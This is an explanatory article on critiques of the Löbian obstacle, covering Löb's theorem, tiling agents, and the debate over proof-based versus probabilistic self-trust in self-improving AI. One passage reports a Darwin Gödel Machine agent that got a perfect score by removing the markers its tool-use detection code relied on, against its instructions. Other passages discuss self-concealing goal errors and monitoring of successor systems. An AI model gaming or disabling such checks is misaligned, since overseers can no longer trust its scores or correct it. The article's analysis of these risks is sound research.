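# Critiques of the Löbian obstacle's relevance to AI safety

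## What is the Löbian obstacle, and why was it raised as a problem for AI?

The Löbian obstacle is a difficulty for an idealised kind of AI that takes an action only after proving, in a fixed system of logic, that the action serves its goal. Such a proof-based agent cannot approve a successor that uses the same logic. It can approve a successor with a weaker logic, but that successor can approve only one whose logic is weaker still. A "successor" is any agent that another agent builds or turns itself into, including each new version of a program that rewrites its own code.

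Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the obstacle in 2013, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. The paper came out of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that shifted that year from AI strategy to technical work on keeping self-improving AI aligned with human interests. Critics have mostly questioned whether the obstacle is relevant to the AI systems people build, rather than disputing the mathematics.

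### Löb's theorem

A formal theory is a set of axioms and rules for deriving further statements, explicit enough for a computer to check every step. Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, is one example. ZFC, the set theory in which mathematicians can carry out nearly all their work, is a much stronger one. A statement is provable in a theory if it can be derived from the axioms in finitely many steps using the rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* notes that provability in a fixed theory of arithmetic, unlike necessity or knowledge, has a single, unproblematic meaning.

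A theory is consistent if it does not prove a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent theory proves everything and is useless as a guide to action. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true.

Proofs are strings of symbols, and numbers can encode strings. A theory of arithmetic can therefore express statements about its own proofs. Write □P for "P is provable in T". It would be natural to expect that T proves □P → P ("if P is provable here, then P is true") for every statement P. Löb's theorem, published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955, rules this out for any consistent theory at least as strong as Peano arithmetic:

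> If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

In other words, T proves "if P is provable, then P is true" only for those statements P that it proves anyway.

The proof constructs a sentence L in arithmetic that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Suppose T proves L. Then T also proves that L is provable, since checking a proof is routine arithmetic, and therefore T proves P. This argument can be carried out inside T, so T proves □L → □P. Now assume that T proves □P → P. Then T also proves □L → P, which is equivalent to L. So T proves L, hence also □L, and therefore P.

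Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem where P is 0 = 1. "If 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" amounts to "T is consistent", so a theory that proves its own consistency also proves 0 = 1.

The theorem can also be useful. *Math for AI safety* (2026) applies it to FairBot, a program for the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, though both do better if neither does. FairBot reads its opponent's source code and cooperates if it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate. When two FairBots meet, let P be "both cooperate". If P is provable, each program finds a proof and cooperates, so □P → P follows from the code alone. By Löb's theorem, P is then provable, and both do cooperate. Proving □P → P therefore also proves P, which helps here but is a problem for a proof-based agent assessing its successor, because that agent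 needs □P → P without P automatically following.

### From the theorem to the obstacle

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) gives a concrete design for a proof-based agent. The agent has a default action, which might be "do nothing", and a clever but untrusted component that suggests alternatives. Each suggestion must come with a proof, in a theory T, that the alternative does at least as well as the default. The agent checks the proof and takes the suggested action if the proof is valid. Otherwise, it takes the default action. Anyone who believes that T is sound can conclude that this agent never does worse than its default, however erratic the suggestions.

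Suppose an agent A of this kind is considering building an agent B, also of this kind, which acts on proofs in T. Leaving the default aside, A needs to reason as follows.

1. A reads B's code and proves: whenever B takes an action, T proves that the action serves the goal.
2. To approve B, A must prove: whenever B takes an action, the action *does* serve the goal.
3. To get from the one to the other, A needs the principle that if T proves "this action serves the goal", then the action serves the goal. That is □P → P, for every P of this form.
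4. Suppose A also reasons in T. If T proved □P → P for each such P, then by Löb's theorem T would prove each P outright. It would prove that every possible action serves the goal, including the disastrous ones.

If the principle were extended to all statements, T would prove 0 = 1, and therefore every statement. So A has to work without the principle, and the approval process stops at step 3. A's designers didn't have this problem because they could rely on their own belief that T is sound, but A cannot repeat, inside T, the argument that justified building it.

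If B showed A a proof in T, A could still check it and draw the same conclusion. The problem is with proofs that B will find later, which A has not seen.

Fallenstein and Soares use what they call the procrastination paradox to show what can go wrong if we add the principle as an axiom anyway and hope that the inconsistency never comes up. An agent wants a certain button pressed and does not care when. It reasons that if it leaves the button alone now, its next version will either press it or have proved that someone will press it later, so waiting is fine. Every later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. The Löbian obstacle prevents an agent that uses plain ZFC from completing this argument, so that agent presses the button at once.

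The obstacle applies to a well-known design, the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had already proposed. A Gödel machine is a program that rewrites any part of its own code as soon as it finds a proof that the rewrite is useful. Fallenstein and Soares argue that it cannot justify a rewrite into another Gödel machine with the same theory, since it cannot prove that theory consistent. They also find that it cannot prove any rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is. The machine cannot rule out that its present theory is inconsistent, in which case it might accept any policy, including, by luck, the best one.

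### The descending ladder

The obvious way to avoid the obstacle is to give A a stronger theory than B. Suppose T₀ is ZFC. T₁ adds to T₀, for every statement, the axiom that if T₀ proves the statement, it is true. T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and so on up to T₄, giving a sequence of five theories. Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because each theory certifies the one before it rather than itself.

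Suppose an agent that reasons in T₄ must keep a reservoir below its flood mark and has written a faster version of its own code. If the new version acts on proofs in T₃, the agent has exactly the axioms it needs for step 3, and it approves the new version. The T₃ agent can later approve a T₂ agent, which can approve a T₁ agent, which can approve a T₀ agent, for a total of four rewrites. The T₀ agent then has no axioms that certify T₀, so it cannot approve even a copy of itself with a single bug fixed. It could drop to something weaker than ZFC, such as Peano arithmetic, but this only extends the sequence.

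Fallenstein and Soares consider the same example starting from T₇, which allows seven rewrites, and do not find it "particularly satisfactory" either. Starting higher only delays the point at which the rewrites run out. Logicians can define infinitely high levels, but an agent at one of those must still give its successor a specific lower level, and every descending sequence of this kind ends after finitely many steps.

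Each step also reduces the agent's mathematical ability. A theory that certifies Peano arithmetic proves things that Peano arithmetic does not. One example is a game in which a player cuts heads off a hydra that grows new ones. Peano arithmetic proves, for each particular height of hydra, that every strategy eventually wins, but it does not prove the general statement for all heights, which the next theory up does. An agent that improves its code while descending the ladder therefore becomes faster but mathematically weaker. Yudkowsky made the same complaint in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, where the stated aim was successors that trust as much mathematics as the original.

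### What the 2013 paper wanted and what it achieved

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had in mind an AI that improves itself many times. Such an AI should still have its original goals at the end, and most of its rewrites should leave most of it unchanged. An agent that could make only drastic changes to itself would be an odd thing to study, and a forced change in the mathematics it relies on is among the most drastic changes it could make.

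They called the property they wanted "tiling", after the way one tile repeats across a floor. A design tiles if agents of that design approve successors of the same design, generation after generation. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) define tiling more generally: a set of properties tiles if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them over time. This definition depends on which modifications are available to the agent, and it does not refer to proofs.

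The 2013 paper did get around the obstacle in a technical sense, and in more than one way. One method uses an endless sequence of theories, U₀, U₁, U₂, …, in which each certifies the next. Without further restrictions, renumbering turns any proof in U₀ into a proof in U₁, so U₀ ends up certifying itself and is inconsistent by Löb's theorem. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore restrict the axiom by which each Uₙ certifies the next theory. It applies only if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in some stronger theory, such as the set theory ZF. A mechanical check can determine whether any particular n meets this condition, but U₀ cannot prove that every n does, so the renumbering argument fails. However, U₀ does prove that some n violates the condition, which means it proves that ZF is inconsistent. Hardly any mathematician believes that, and few people would want an AI to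 believe it.

Their other method adds a number κ to the theory without fixing its value. When a successor proves that an action is safe for κ steps, its parent may conclude that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps, provided κ is above zero. Seen from outside the theory, κ can be arbitrarily large, so the chain of approvals can be arbitrarily long. It is unclear what κ would mean to an agent that reasoned this way, and the paper did not offer either system as the mind of a realistic agent.

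The same year, Benja Fallenstein removed the false belief about ZF. In this sequence, every theory is sound and each certifies the next, but only for a restricted class of statements. The class includes claims that some checkable condition holds at every future time, such as "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world" for all t. That covers much of what a safety proof would need. So the Löbian obstacle blocks the most straightforward design for a self-approving agent, but it does not prove that no such agent can exist.

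The larger gap was in handling probability. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff extended their formalism to deterministic environments that the agent only partly knows, and very crudely to agents that maximise expected utility (the average value of outcomes, weighted by probability). They did not find a basic decision rule for a self-modifying agent that works with probabilities throughout. One difficulty is that new evidence can lower a probability but cannot invalidate a proof. Another is that an agent with limited computing power cannot find the best option, and a rule of accepting any option that is good enough turned out to be too weak. Demski and colleagues did not sketch tiling results for expected-utility agents until 2025.

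### Vingean reflection and highly reliable agent design

A cannot simply work out what B will do and check each action, because if it could, B would be no smarter than A. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict minds more capable than their own. Vingean reflection is reasoning reliably about a more capable agent whose particular decisions one cannot predict. LessWrong's *Vingean reflection* illustrates it with Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew how it searched the tree of possible games, which gave them good grounds to believe it would be trying to win.

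Vingean reflection was one part of MIRI's research on the principles of good reasoning and decision-making, which it called highly reliable agent design (HRAD). *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) lists three other topics alongside it: how an agent should model a world that contains the agent, how it should choose between actions, and how it should handle logical uncertainty (uncertainty about facts that follow from what it already knows but take too much computation to deduce). It describes the Löbian obstacle as an open problem within Vingean reflection. An agent should be able to reason that its successor thinks much as it does, that its own thinking is sound, and that the successor's thinking is therefore sound too, but in formal logic this inference leads to inconsistency.

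MIRI's *New report* (2015) calls it unlikely that real agents would run on proofs alone, but defends proof-based agents as the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available, a toy model from which more realistic work might learn. Theorists still cite the obstacle. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as one of two formal limits on self-improving AI and aims only for approximate trust in a successor over a bounded period. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) places its results on verified self-modification in the same line of work. These citations are evidence that the problem remains useful in theory, but not that any working system has run into it.

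People began to doubt the obstacle's practical importance soon after it was identified. In a *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds AI safety research among other causes, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt disputed that AI researchers generally recognised reflection as an important problem. While considering a grant to MIRI, Open Philanthropy gathered *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had helped to refine the tiling paper at a MIRI workshop, also raised criticisms, as did Daniel Dewey in 2017, when he worked at Open Philanthropy.

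Critics repeatedly raise three objections. The first is that real AI systems do not act on proofs, so a limit on proof may not affect them. The second is that capable agents reason with probabilities, and Löb's theorem may not apply to probabilistic reasoning. The third is that engineers train modern AI systems on data instead of deriving them from a theory of ideal reasoning, so it is uncertain whether a flaw in the theory would appear in those systems.

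## Does the obstacle matter if real AI systems do not act on proofs?

Yudkowsky's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), a post on the forum LessWrong, presented a draft of the tiling paper and invited comments. Nick Beckstead, later a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, doubted that anything like the obstacle would come up in practice and asked for an example of a plausible self-modification that would trigger it.

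Beckstead argued that safety groups don't need to study the obstacle in advance. Evolution produced humans, who make plans that depend on their own future judgement without getting stuck on Löb's theorem, and AI developers will presumably produce machines that can do the same. So either the obstacle never affects a working AI, or developers will remove it in the ordinary course of getting their systems to work. Beckstead also thought that few upgrades would involve the obstacle, since an AI can judge that a faster computer or a better search algorithm will help without vouching for its whole way of reasoning.

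Christiano answered with an example that involves no upgrade. Someone offers an agent $10 to kill itself. A proof-based agent can justify refusing only by proving that staying alive is worth more than $10, which depends on what it will do later. Another commenter, Wei Dai, explained why it can't prove this. Suppose the agent will one day have the option of blowing up the Earth. It cannot prove that its theory is consistent, so it cannot rule out that it will then "prove" that blowing up the Earth is best. As far as it can prove, staying alive could be worse than dying. Wei Dai took this to be a defect of deciding purely by proof, with little connection to self-modification. Beckstead likewise wanted to reply that only agents that use proofs have the problem.

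Christiano accepted that real agents probably won't use logic so naively, but argued that theorists had no formal account of an agent that has good reasons to trust its own reasoning. They had proved that a broad class of agents fails and had not found a class that succeeds. He also thought Beckstead's argument proved too much. Humans reason without a formal system of logic, so a critic could have used the same argument to tell the first logicians that formalising logic would not help build thinking machines. Beckstead replied that his claim was weaker. He expected developers to get past the obstacle somehow, perhaps in a very different way from humans.

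Christiano still worried that people might build powerful AI without a good theory of how it behaves. He remarked that engineers might have built deep neural networks by experiment even if nobody had discovered proof or probability, but they would have been worse at reasoning about what those networks do. Developers later built neural networks largely by experiment, which counts against the hope that ordinary development would supply the missing theory. The resulting systems plan, write code and correct their own work without that theory, which supports the other half of Beckstead's argument.

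Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky presented the obstacle as a danger in itself. Christiano said that nobody expects the world to end because someone built an AI that couldn't handle the Löbian obstacle. Yudkowsky agreed that it was not "a top-priority scary thing" and valued it as a precise example of standard methods failing on self-reference. But he expected problems with self-reference in general to be deadly, because they threaten the stability of an AI's goals as it modifies itself.

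### Heuristic reasoners and finite chains of trust

One of Open Philanthropy's reviewers raised the objection again in 2016, expecting future agents to be heuristic reasoners, which use logic where it helps but don't fundamentally work by proving theorems. The reviewer also suggested two easier ways around the obstacle for an agent that does use proofs. Its designers could add enough axioms for it to approve successors down to any chosen finite depth, as in the descending ladder of theories. Or they could build it from modules and let it improve each one, provided the module keeps some fairly weak properties.

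Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, conceded most of the premise in his reply, *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016). He wrote that practical advanced AI systems "will almost certainly not be logic-based", and that the systems MIRI had in mind need not resemble theorem provers any more than humans do. MIRI used logic, he explained, because it is the main tool mathematics has for handling claims such as "this program outputs 7", and would happily use better tools as they became available.

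Soares agreed that finite depth helps in a sense, but MIRI was not planning to run such an agent. It regarded the failure as a symptom of a gap in the theory of reasoning, which a longer ladder would not close. This is a reasonable motive for research, but it concedes much of the practical objection. If ZFC is sound, so is every theory on the ladder above it, and an agent that starts a million levels up can approve a million rewrites, which would probably be enough for an engineer who wanted a proof-based agent.

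Soares reports only that MIRI tried using modules and quickly found that it didn't help. A likely reason is that one of the modules has to check proposed changes. The agent can test a new vision module against a fixed specification, but to approve a new checker as strong as the old one, it again needs the principle that whatever the checker accepts is true.

### The chess analogy

If practical systems won't be logic-based, the case for studying the obstacle depends on how much a toy model can teach. Yudkowsky defends the toy model in his post by comparing it with chess. Knowing how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power still leaves someone a long way from building Deep Blue, but anyone who can't explain even that is confused about the game and has no hope of building a chess computer with limited power. Yudkowsky wanted an equivalent explanation of self-modification with unlimited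 computing power, though he admitted that he couldn't be certain the two cases were alike.

The comparison works for chess because Deep Blue's search is a cut-down version of perfect play. Deep Blue followed lines for a limited number of moves and then estimated who was winning, whereas a perfect player would follow every line to the end of the game. It is much less clear that a practical self-improving AI would be a cut-down version of a proof-based agent.

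Soares argued that if a heuristic approximates something that wouldn't work, the heuristic probably won't work well either. He added that diagonalization, the kind of self-referential construction used to prove Löb's theorem, is not specific to logic. This is a fair warning about heuristics that approximate proof search, but the reviewer's point was that the heuristics wouldn't approximate proof search, and Soares doesn't show that they would. He also grants that humans more or less trust themselves most of the time, so at least one kind of heuristic reasoner can mostly trust itself.

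Engineers can often work around impossibility theorems. No program can decide for every program whether it halts, but programmers can still prove that particular programs halt by writing ones that are easy to analyse. The Löbian obstacle is harder to avoid this way because it applies even to the simplest useful case, an agent approving an exact copy of itself, though only if the agent requires a proof.

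In the *Tiling Agents* thread, the mathematician Jonah Sinick objected more broadly that there might be ten billion equally plausible models of a future AI, so work on any one of them was very unlikely to be relevant. He suggested that one could equally well model self-improving AI on the Chinese economy, or on a chess program that adjusts its own scoring rules. Yudkowsky replied that ideas carry over from one design to another, and that by Sinick's standard no AI research of the previous sixty years could have been useful. Yudkowsky said he would have welcomed a paper on how one economy could build another while keeping its basic prices fixed.

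Yudkowsky has the stronger theoretical argument in this exchange. The tiling paper let researchers state exactly why its method fails for agents that use probabilities. This makes the paper useful to theorists, but it is no reason to think an AI developer will ever encounter the obstacle.

### How reliable does each change have to be?

Yudkowsky had another reason for wanting something like proof, and it doesn't depend on AI systems resembling theorem provers. He imagined an AI making a billion successive changes to itself. If each change has an independent probability p of causing disaster, the probability of avoiding disaster through n changes is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.1%, the chance of avoiding disaster is 99% over ten changes but only 37% over 1,000. For a 99% chance over a billion changes, p would have to be about one in a hundred billion.

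Ordinary testing can't establish a failure rate as low as one in a hundred billion. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below even 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 independent trials without a failure, because a system that fails 0.1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing that many. For one in a hundred billion, the tester would need about 300 billion trials for every change. Proofs avoid this problem because, if the axioms are true, everything that follows from them is true, no matter how many proofs there are.

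Sinick asked why an AI would need billions of changes when humans don't. Christiano developed this reply in *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, where he calls the talk of "billions" misleading and suggests "tens" as the relevant number in the most extreme case. Once AI does most of the designing of AI, a few improvements are enough to make earlier systems obsolete. Ten improvements of 30% each multiply efficiency by 1.3¹⁰, or more than 13, and 53 such improvements would multiply it by more than a million.

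Developers can also collect small edits and approve them together once the package amounts to a 30% improvement, which Christiano estimates would slow progress by less than a quarter. The failures of related changes tend to be highly correlated, so a package of a thousand edits doesn't carry a thousand independent risks.

The number of changes matters a great deal, but so does the risk of each one:

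| Number of changes | Survival at 0.01% risk each | Survival at 0.1% risk each | Survival at 1% risk each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.4% |
| 53 | 99.5% | 94.8% | 58.7% |
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.004% |

If each change carried a 1% risk, even Christiano's "tens" of changes would be alarming, so he needs a separate argument that each change can be fairly safe. He worries most about self-concealing errors, where the program behaves almost exactly as intended but has a subtly different aim. He thinks avoiding this kind of bug is much easier than avoiding all bugs. Earlier versions of a system can monitor later ones, and an unforeseen situation is unlikely to cause bugs in several supervisory systems at once. An AI with human-level judgement could also assess its successors' reliability as well as its designers could, so the designers can leave much of the problem to it.

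Benja Fallenstein had already questioned that last step in the 2013 thread. Humans evolved enough self-trust to plan, but it never had to be reliable over millions of rewrites. Fallenstein described an AI with roughly human self-trust whose goals break down repeatedly, so that its operators have to repair it every 50,000 rewrites or so. Eventually the AI finds a proper solution and keeps whatever goals it has at that moment. In this scenario, people can still build a powerful AI despite the obstacle, but it is harder to build one with the right goals. But the scenario requires a very large number of rewrites, so it depends on the assumption that Christiano rejects.

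### Is proof the only way to stop risk from accumulating?

Jacob Steinhardt argued in the same thread that statistics offers another way to limit the total risk over a long series of changes. He proposed using martingales, random processes whose expected next value equals their present value. Fallenstein worked out a version for AI. Let X be a measure of the AI's quality between 0 and 1, where 0 means an irrecoverable catastrophe. Suppose the AI makes only changes that don't lower the expected value of X. If X starts at 0.95, its expected value at any later time is at least 0.95. Since X is never more than 1, its expected value can't exceed the probability that X is above 0. So the probability of having avoided catastrophe is at least 95%, however many changes the AI has made.

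This shows that a long series of individually risky changes need not end in disaster. But Fallenstein thought the argument mostly restated the goal, since it doesn't explain how to measure X or how to find changes that keep its expected value up. Steinhardt replied that the restatement suggests taking a risk only if you expect to learn enough from it to reduce later risks. Yudkowsky didn't see where the underlying statistical guarantees would come from, because each change of circumstances could invalidate them.

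The two of them argued about such guarantees again in October 2013, in a conversation whose transcript MIRI (2014) published. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, also took part. Yudkowsky said that he trusted a statistical guarantee within the conditions it covered. If a thousand independent draws from a barrel have all been good, the next is very probably good too. But an AI that passes 10,000 simulated trials and then acts in the real world faces different conditions, he argued, and becoming superintelligent would change them further. He didn't believe that testing could give even 90% confidence in such a system.

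His example was an AI whose actual goal is to make people smile. At first, it can do this only by making them happy, but later it becomes able to produce smiling faces directly and stops trying to make people happy. Amodei and Steinhardt found this AI implausibly brittle. Steinhardt pointed out that the world changes all the time, so a system that can't cope with change would fail long before it became superintelligent.

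Yudkowsky answered that the AI in the example had understood the world correctly and that the programmers had misunderstood the AI. When a system has false beliefs, its predictions fail, and its working parts can detect the error. If something alters a tenth of its goals, no failed prediction reveals the change to the rest of the system. This is a serious problem for Christiano's reliance on testing, because the self-concealing errors he worries about are errors in goals. More tests won't reveal them if the system behaves well in every test.

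Amodei also asked whether Yudkowsky would put a learned component into a safe AI if nobody could say in detail how it worked, such as a hypothetical Google visual system that could guide a robot or a plane. Yudkowsky was basically happy to, as long as engineers understood the learning algorithm and the component only supplied beliefs about the world. He wanted more rigour in the parts that choose actions, and the most in the parts that rewrite the system. Even there, he didn't want proofs about the outside world, which he thought logic describes badly. The AI would reason about the world with probabilities and prove only that a change to its reasoning was an expected improvement, without a new risk of error at each step.

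The disagreement was therefore narrower than whether AI systems should use proofs. Yudkowsky wanted something like proof at the core of self-modification and would accept statistical methods in much of the rest. His proposal assumes that engineers can separate that core from the rest, but in an agent built on a large language model, one learned network typically interprets the situation, decides what to do and writes any changes to the agent's code.

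### Self-rewriting programs that rely on tests

In 2025, Jenny Zhang and colleagues took the opposite approach to Yudkowsky's with the Darwin Gödel Machine. They considered it impossible in practice to prove most changes beneficial, as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires, so they tested changes on coding benchmarks instead.

Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a program that gives it tools and instructions. At each step, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent examines records of its past attempts and edits its own program, while the language model stays the same. The system then tests the new version on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. Weaker versions stay in the archive because they sometimes lead to better ones. After 80 steps, the best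 agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages.

No agent in this system has to trust its successor, because a fixed outer program, which the agents can't rewrite, runs the tests and maintains the archive. The obstacle doesn't arise, because nothing in the process requires the principle that whatever a successor proves is true. But testing gives a much weaker guarantee than a proof would. A score of 50% on 200 tasks has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a test of that size can identify a clearly better programmer but can't detect a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster.

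The Darwin Gödel Machine also provided a small example of a change that defeats a test. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop agents from claiming to have used tools they hadn't used. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the detection code relied on, although its instructions forbade this. The researchers noticed by examining the changes, as Christiano would have predicted, but the score alone would have misled them. Demski and colleagues state the general concern without mentioning proofs. They argue that designers must ensure an AI won't be motivated to remove its safeguards, whether by modifying itself or by manipulating people.

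In 2026, leading AI models write long mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step. These models still aren't proof-based agents in the relevant sense, because they choose which lemma to try next by learned judgement and can answer a question or edit a file without proving anything. The checker only has to verify the finished proof, which Löb's theorem doesn't prevent.

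MIRI had a similar division of labour in mind when it worked on theorem provers that can reason about themselves. Soares wrote that building practical AI systems out of them was "in no way the goal" and that MIRI hoped to encourage better tools for verifying safety-critical software that adapts. One of the 2016 reviewers noted that MIRI, in its paper on the subject, had not yet tried its method on a concrete self-updating program. The obstacle would matter in practice if engineers let an AI replace its proof checker with an equally strong one only after the AI had proved, from the old checker's axioms, that everything the new one accepts is true. Engineers can avoid the obstacle by keeping the old checker or by deciding for themselves whether to trust the new one.

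## Does the obstacle survive if the agent reasons with probabilities?

Löb's theorem limits what a theory can prove about itself, but an agent can be confident of something it can't prove. For example, an agent that accepts every axiom of Peano arithmetic can assign 99% probability to Peano arithmetic being consistent without contradicting itself. Christiano's main objection to the obstacle relies on this kind of confidence.

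Christiano set out the argument in *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, which he had published by September 2016, when an Open Philanthropy reviewer cited it. He imagines an agent A that shares our values and estimates any quantity, empirical or mathematical, as well as we do. A is considering a future that contains another agent B, either a new design or a later version of A. A can estimate how good that future would be on average, just as it estimates other quantities. If B has the same goals, A will see that B's existence tends to be good and will give it the right weight.

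Suppose the agent that manages a reservoir scores a year without a flood as 100 and a year with one as −900. It estimates that its present code allows a flood in 2% of years, for an average score of 80. Tests suggest that a faster version would allow a flood in 1% of years, for an average of 90, so the agent approves it. The agent can do this without assuming that everything the new version proves is true. It can also refuse an offer of $10 to kill itself, because it estimates that staying alive is worth more.

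Like Beckstead, Christiano expects developers to solve the problem on the way to human-level AI. If designers omit some valid pattern of reasoning, he doubts that their AI would treat it as an error and build successors that reject it too, because an AI that wants accurate predictions will provisionally adopt whatever patterns of reasoning produce them. Humans have no axiom of self-trust either, and trust themselves as far as their track record warrants.

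### Trusting yourself like a wise peer

Christiano thinks an agent should treat its own judgement much as it treats a wise peer's. If a good doctor says a mole is harmless, that is strong evidence, but a biopsy can override it. A proof-based agent needs a much stricter kind of trust, in which nothing it learns later can count against what its successor has proved.

Christiano considers the sentence X, "I assign this sentence less than 50% probability". X is true if he assigns it 49% and false if he assigns it 50% or more. So an agent that knows exactly what probability it assigns to X always has a reason to assign a different one. Christiano treats the discovery that he assigns X 49% as new evidence that X is true, so he changes his mind and believes X. In the same way, anyone who learned "I assign Y 49%, and Y is true" would stop assigning Y 49%. X has to refer to the probability he assigns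 at a fixed time, such as noon, because otherwise changing his mind would make X false. Christiano's answer leaves open what probability to assign at noon.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) identifies the assumptions about belief that cause the trouble. Once an agent can form sentences about its own beliefs, three rules are enough to derive Löb's theorem:

- If it believes P, and believes that P implies Q, it believes Q.
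- If it believes P, it believes that it believes P.
- It believes everything that its logic proves.

Most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy build on logics that include these rules, and those logics become inconsistent when the agent can reflect in this way. The first rule fails for degrees of belief. Someone who is 99% sure of P and 99% sure that P implies Q may be only 98% sure of Q. If "believing" means being at least 99% sure, the usual derivation of Löb's theorem fails.

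The reviewer who cited Christiano had also considered the problem in detail, and thought reflection was probably not a problem for probabilistic reasoners that judge their own reliability by the kinds of evidence humans use. The reviewer added that anyone who found the case clear-cut had probably not engaged with the other side. Soares agreed with most of this, and also agreed that principled probabilistic reasoning probably wouldn't run into similar problems with reflection. This was a large concession from MIRI's director, although he still wanted a formal theory to back up the intuition. He thought the real disagreement was about how hard it is to align smarter-than-human AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons.

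MIRI researchers had earlier cautioned that an AI that uses probabilities to reason about the world might still use deduction to work out what another AI's source code does. That is plausible, but it covers only the first step in agent A's approval of a successor B, which is to show that B acts only when a theory T proves that the action serves the goal. A can take the remaining step with probabilities. If A is 99.9999% confident that T proves no false statements of this kind, it can be at least that confident that all of B's actions serve the goal. This figure doesn't fall over a long line of successors that use T, because they all depend on the same assumption. A still needs a basis for its 99.9999% confidence.

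### Can an agent trust its logic without proving it sound?

One critic tries to avoid the obstacle without probabilities. They accept Löb's theorem and the proofs in the tiling paper, but reject the definition of trust that turns them into an obstacle. Any agent that acts on proofs in a logic L already assumes, without proof, that L's theorems describe its world correctly. This assumption is about how L's symbols correspond to things in the world, which L cannot express. On this view, the assumption should cover B's proofs in L just as it covers A's. The critic adds that a definition under which agents can't trust themselves must be faulty, since people trust their own logical reasoning every day.

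This proposal doesn't describe a different agent. If A's assumption doesn't affect its decisions, A is still the agent in the tiling paper and still can't approve B. If the assumption does affect them, A in effect reasons in a stronger logic L′, which is L plus the claim that L is sound. A can then approve an agent that acts on L alone, but not one that uses L′ as A does, so each successor must still use a weaker logic than the agent that approves it.

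The critic replies that A only needs B to produce valid proofs in L, and that making sure B then acts as promised is a separate problem. But approving a successor means relying on what it will do, so this reply sets aside the hard part. The proposal works better for an agent that uses logic as one of several tools and decides when to rely on it by some other means, such as learned judgement. Such an agent can escape the obstacle, but it is no longer proof-based.

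### Probabilistic reflection

The first formal attempt to use probabilities came out of a week-long MIRI workshop. The logician Alfred Tarski had proved that no sufficiently expressive language can contain its own truth predicate, a formula that picks out exactly the true sentences. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced what it called a loophole. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász had shown that a language can contain a symbol P for the probabilities that a reasoner assigns to the language's own sentences. P obeys a reflection principle for every sentence φ and all numbers a and b:

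> If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P("φ") < b) = 1.

If the reasoner's probability for a sentence φ lies strictly between two bounds, the reasoner is certain that it does. The reasoner can therefore know its own probabilities to any finite precision, though not exactly. Yudkowsky's example in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* is the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%". The reasoner assigns it almost exactly 30%, and thinks there is about a 30% chance that its probability is slightly under 30% and a 70% chance that it is slightly over.

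Yudkowsky said that this result did not resolve the Löbian obstacle. The proof shows that suitable probabilities exist but not how to compute them, and nobody had worked through an example of a self-modifying agent that used them.

Readers of his post soon found that the principle allows bad decisions. In one example, an agent can take 5 for certain or accept a bet that pays 10 unless a sentence G is true. G states that the agent gives G less than 10% probability. The agent gives G 10%, which makes the bet worth about 9. However, the agent evaluates each option using the probability of G *given that it takes that option*. If it is almost certain to take the 5, then accepting the bet has almost no probability, and the principle allows the agent to think that G would be more than 50% likely if it accepted. The bet then appears to be worth less than 5, so the agent takes the 5, as it expected.

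Steinhardt thought MIRI had oversold the result. He found it interesting, but he thought human reasoning was so far from running into the difficulties of Gödel and Löb that those difficulties were a strange place to start. Christiano agreed that MIRI had overstated the result's significance, and described his work there as plausibly but not obviously a significant contribution. He still saw the lack of a formal account of self-trust as a real gap.

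### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes probabilities that a computer can calculate, at least in principle. It treats the reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. A share in each mathematical sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price is the reasoner's probability for the sentence. A slow process keeps proving theorems while the market runs. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficient strategy and a limit on possible losses can make unlimited profits from its prices. A lasting mistake that an efficient program could spot would let some trader profit, so a logical inductor has to correct it. *Math for AI safety* suggests that a program could use such prices to estimate how likely an unfamiliar program is to cooperate before any proof is available.

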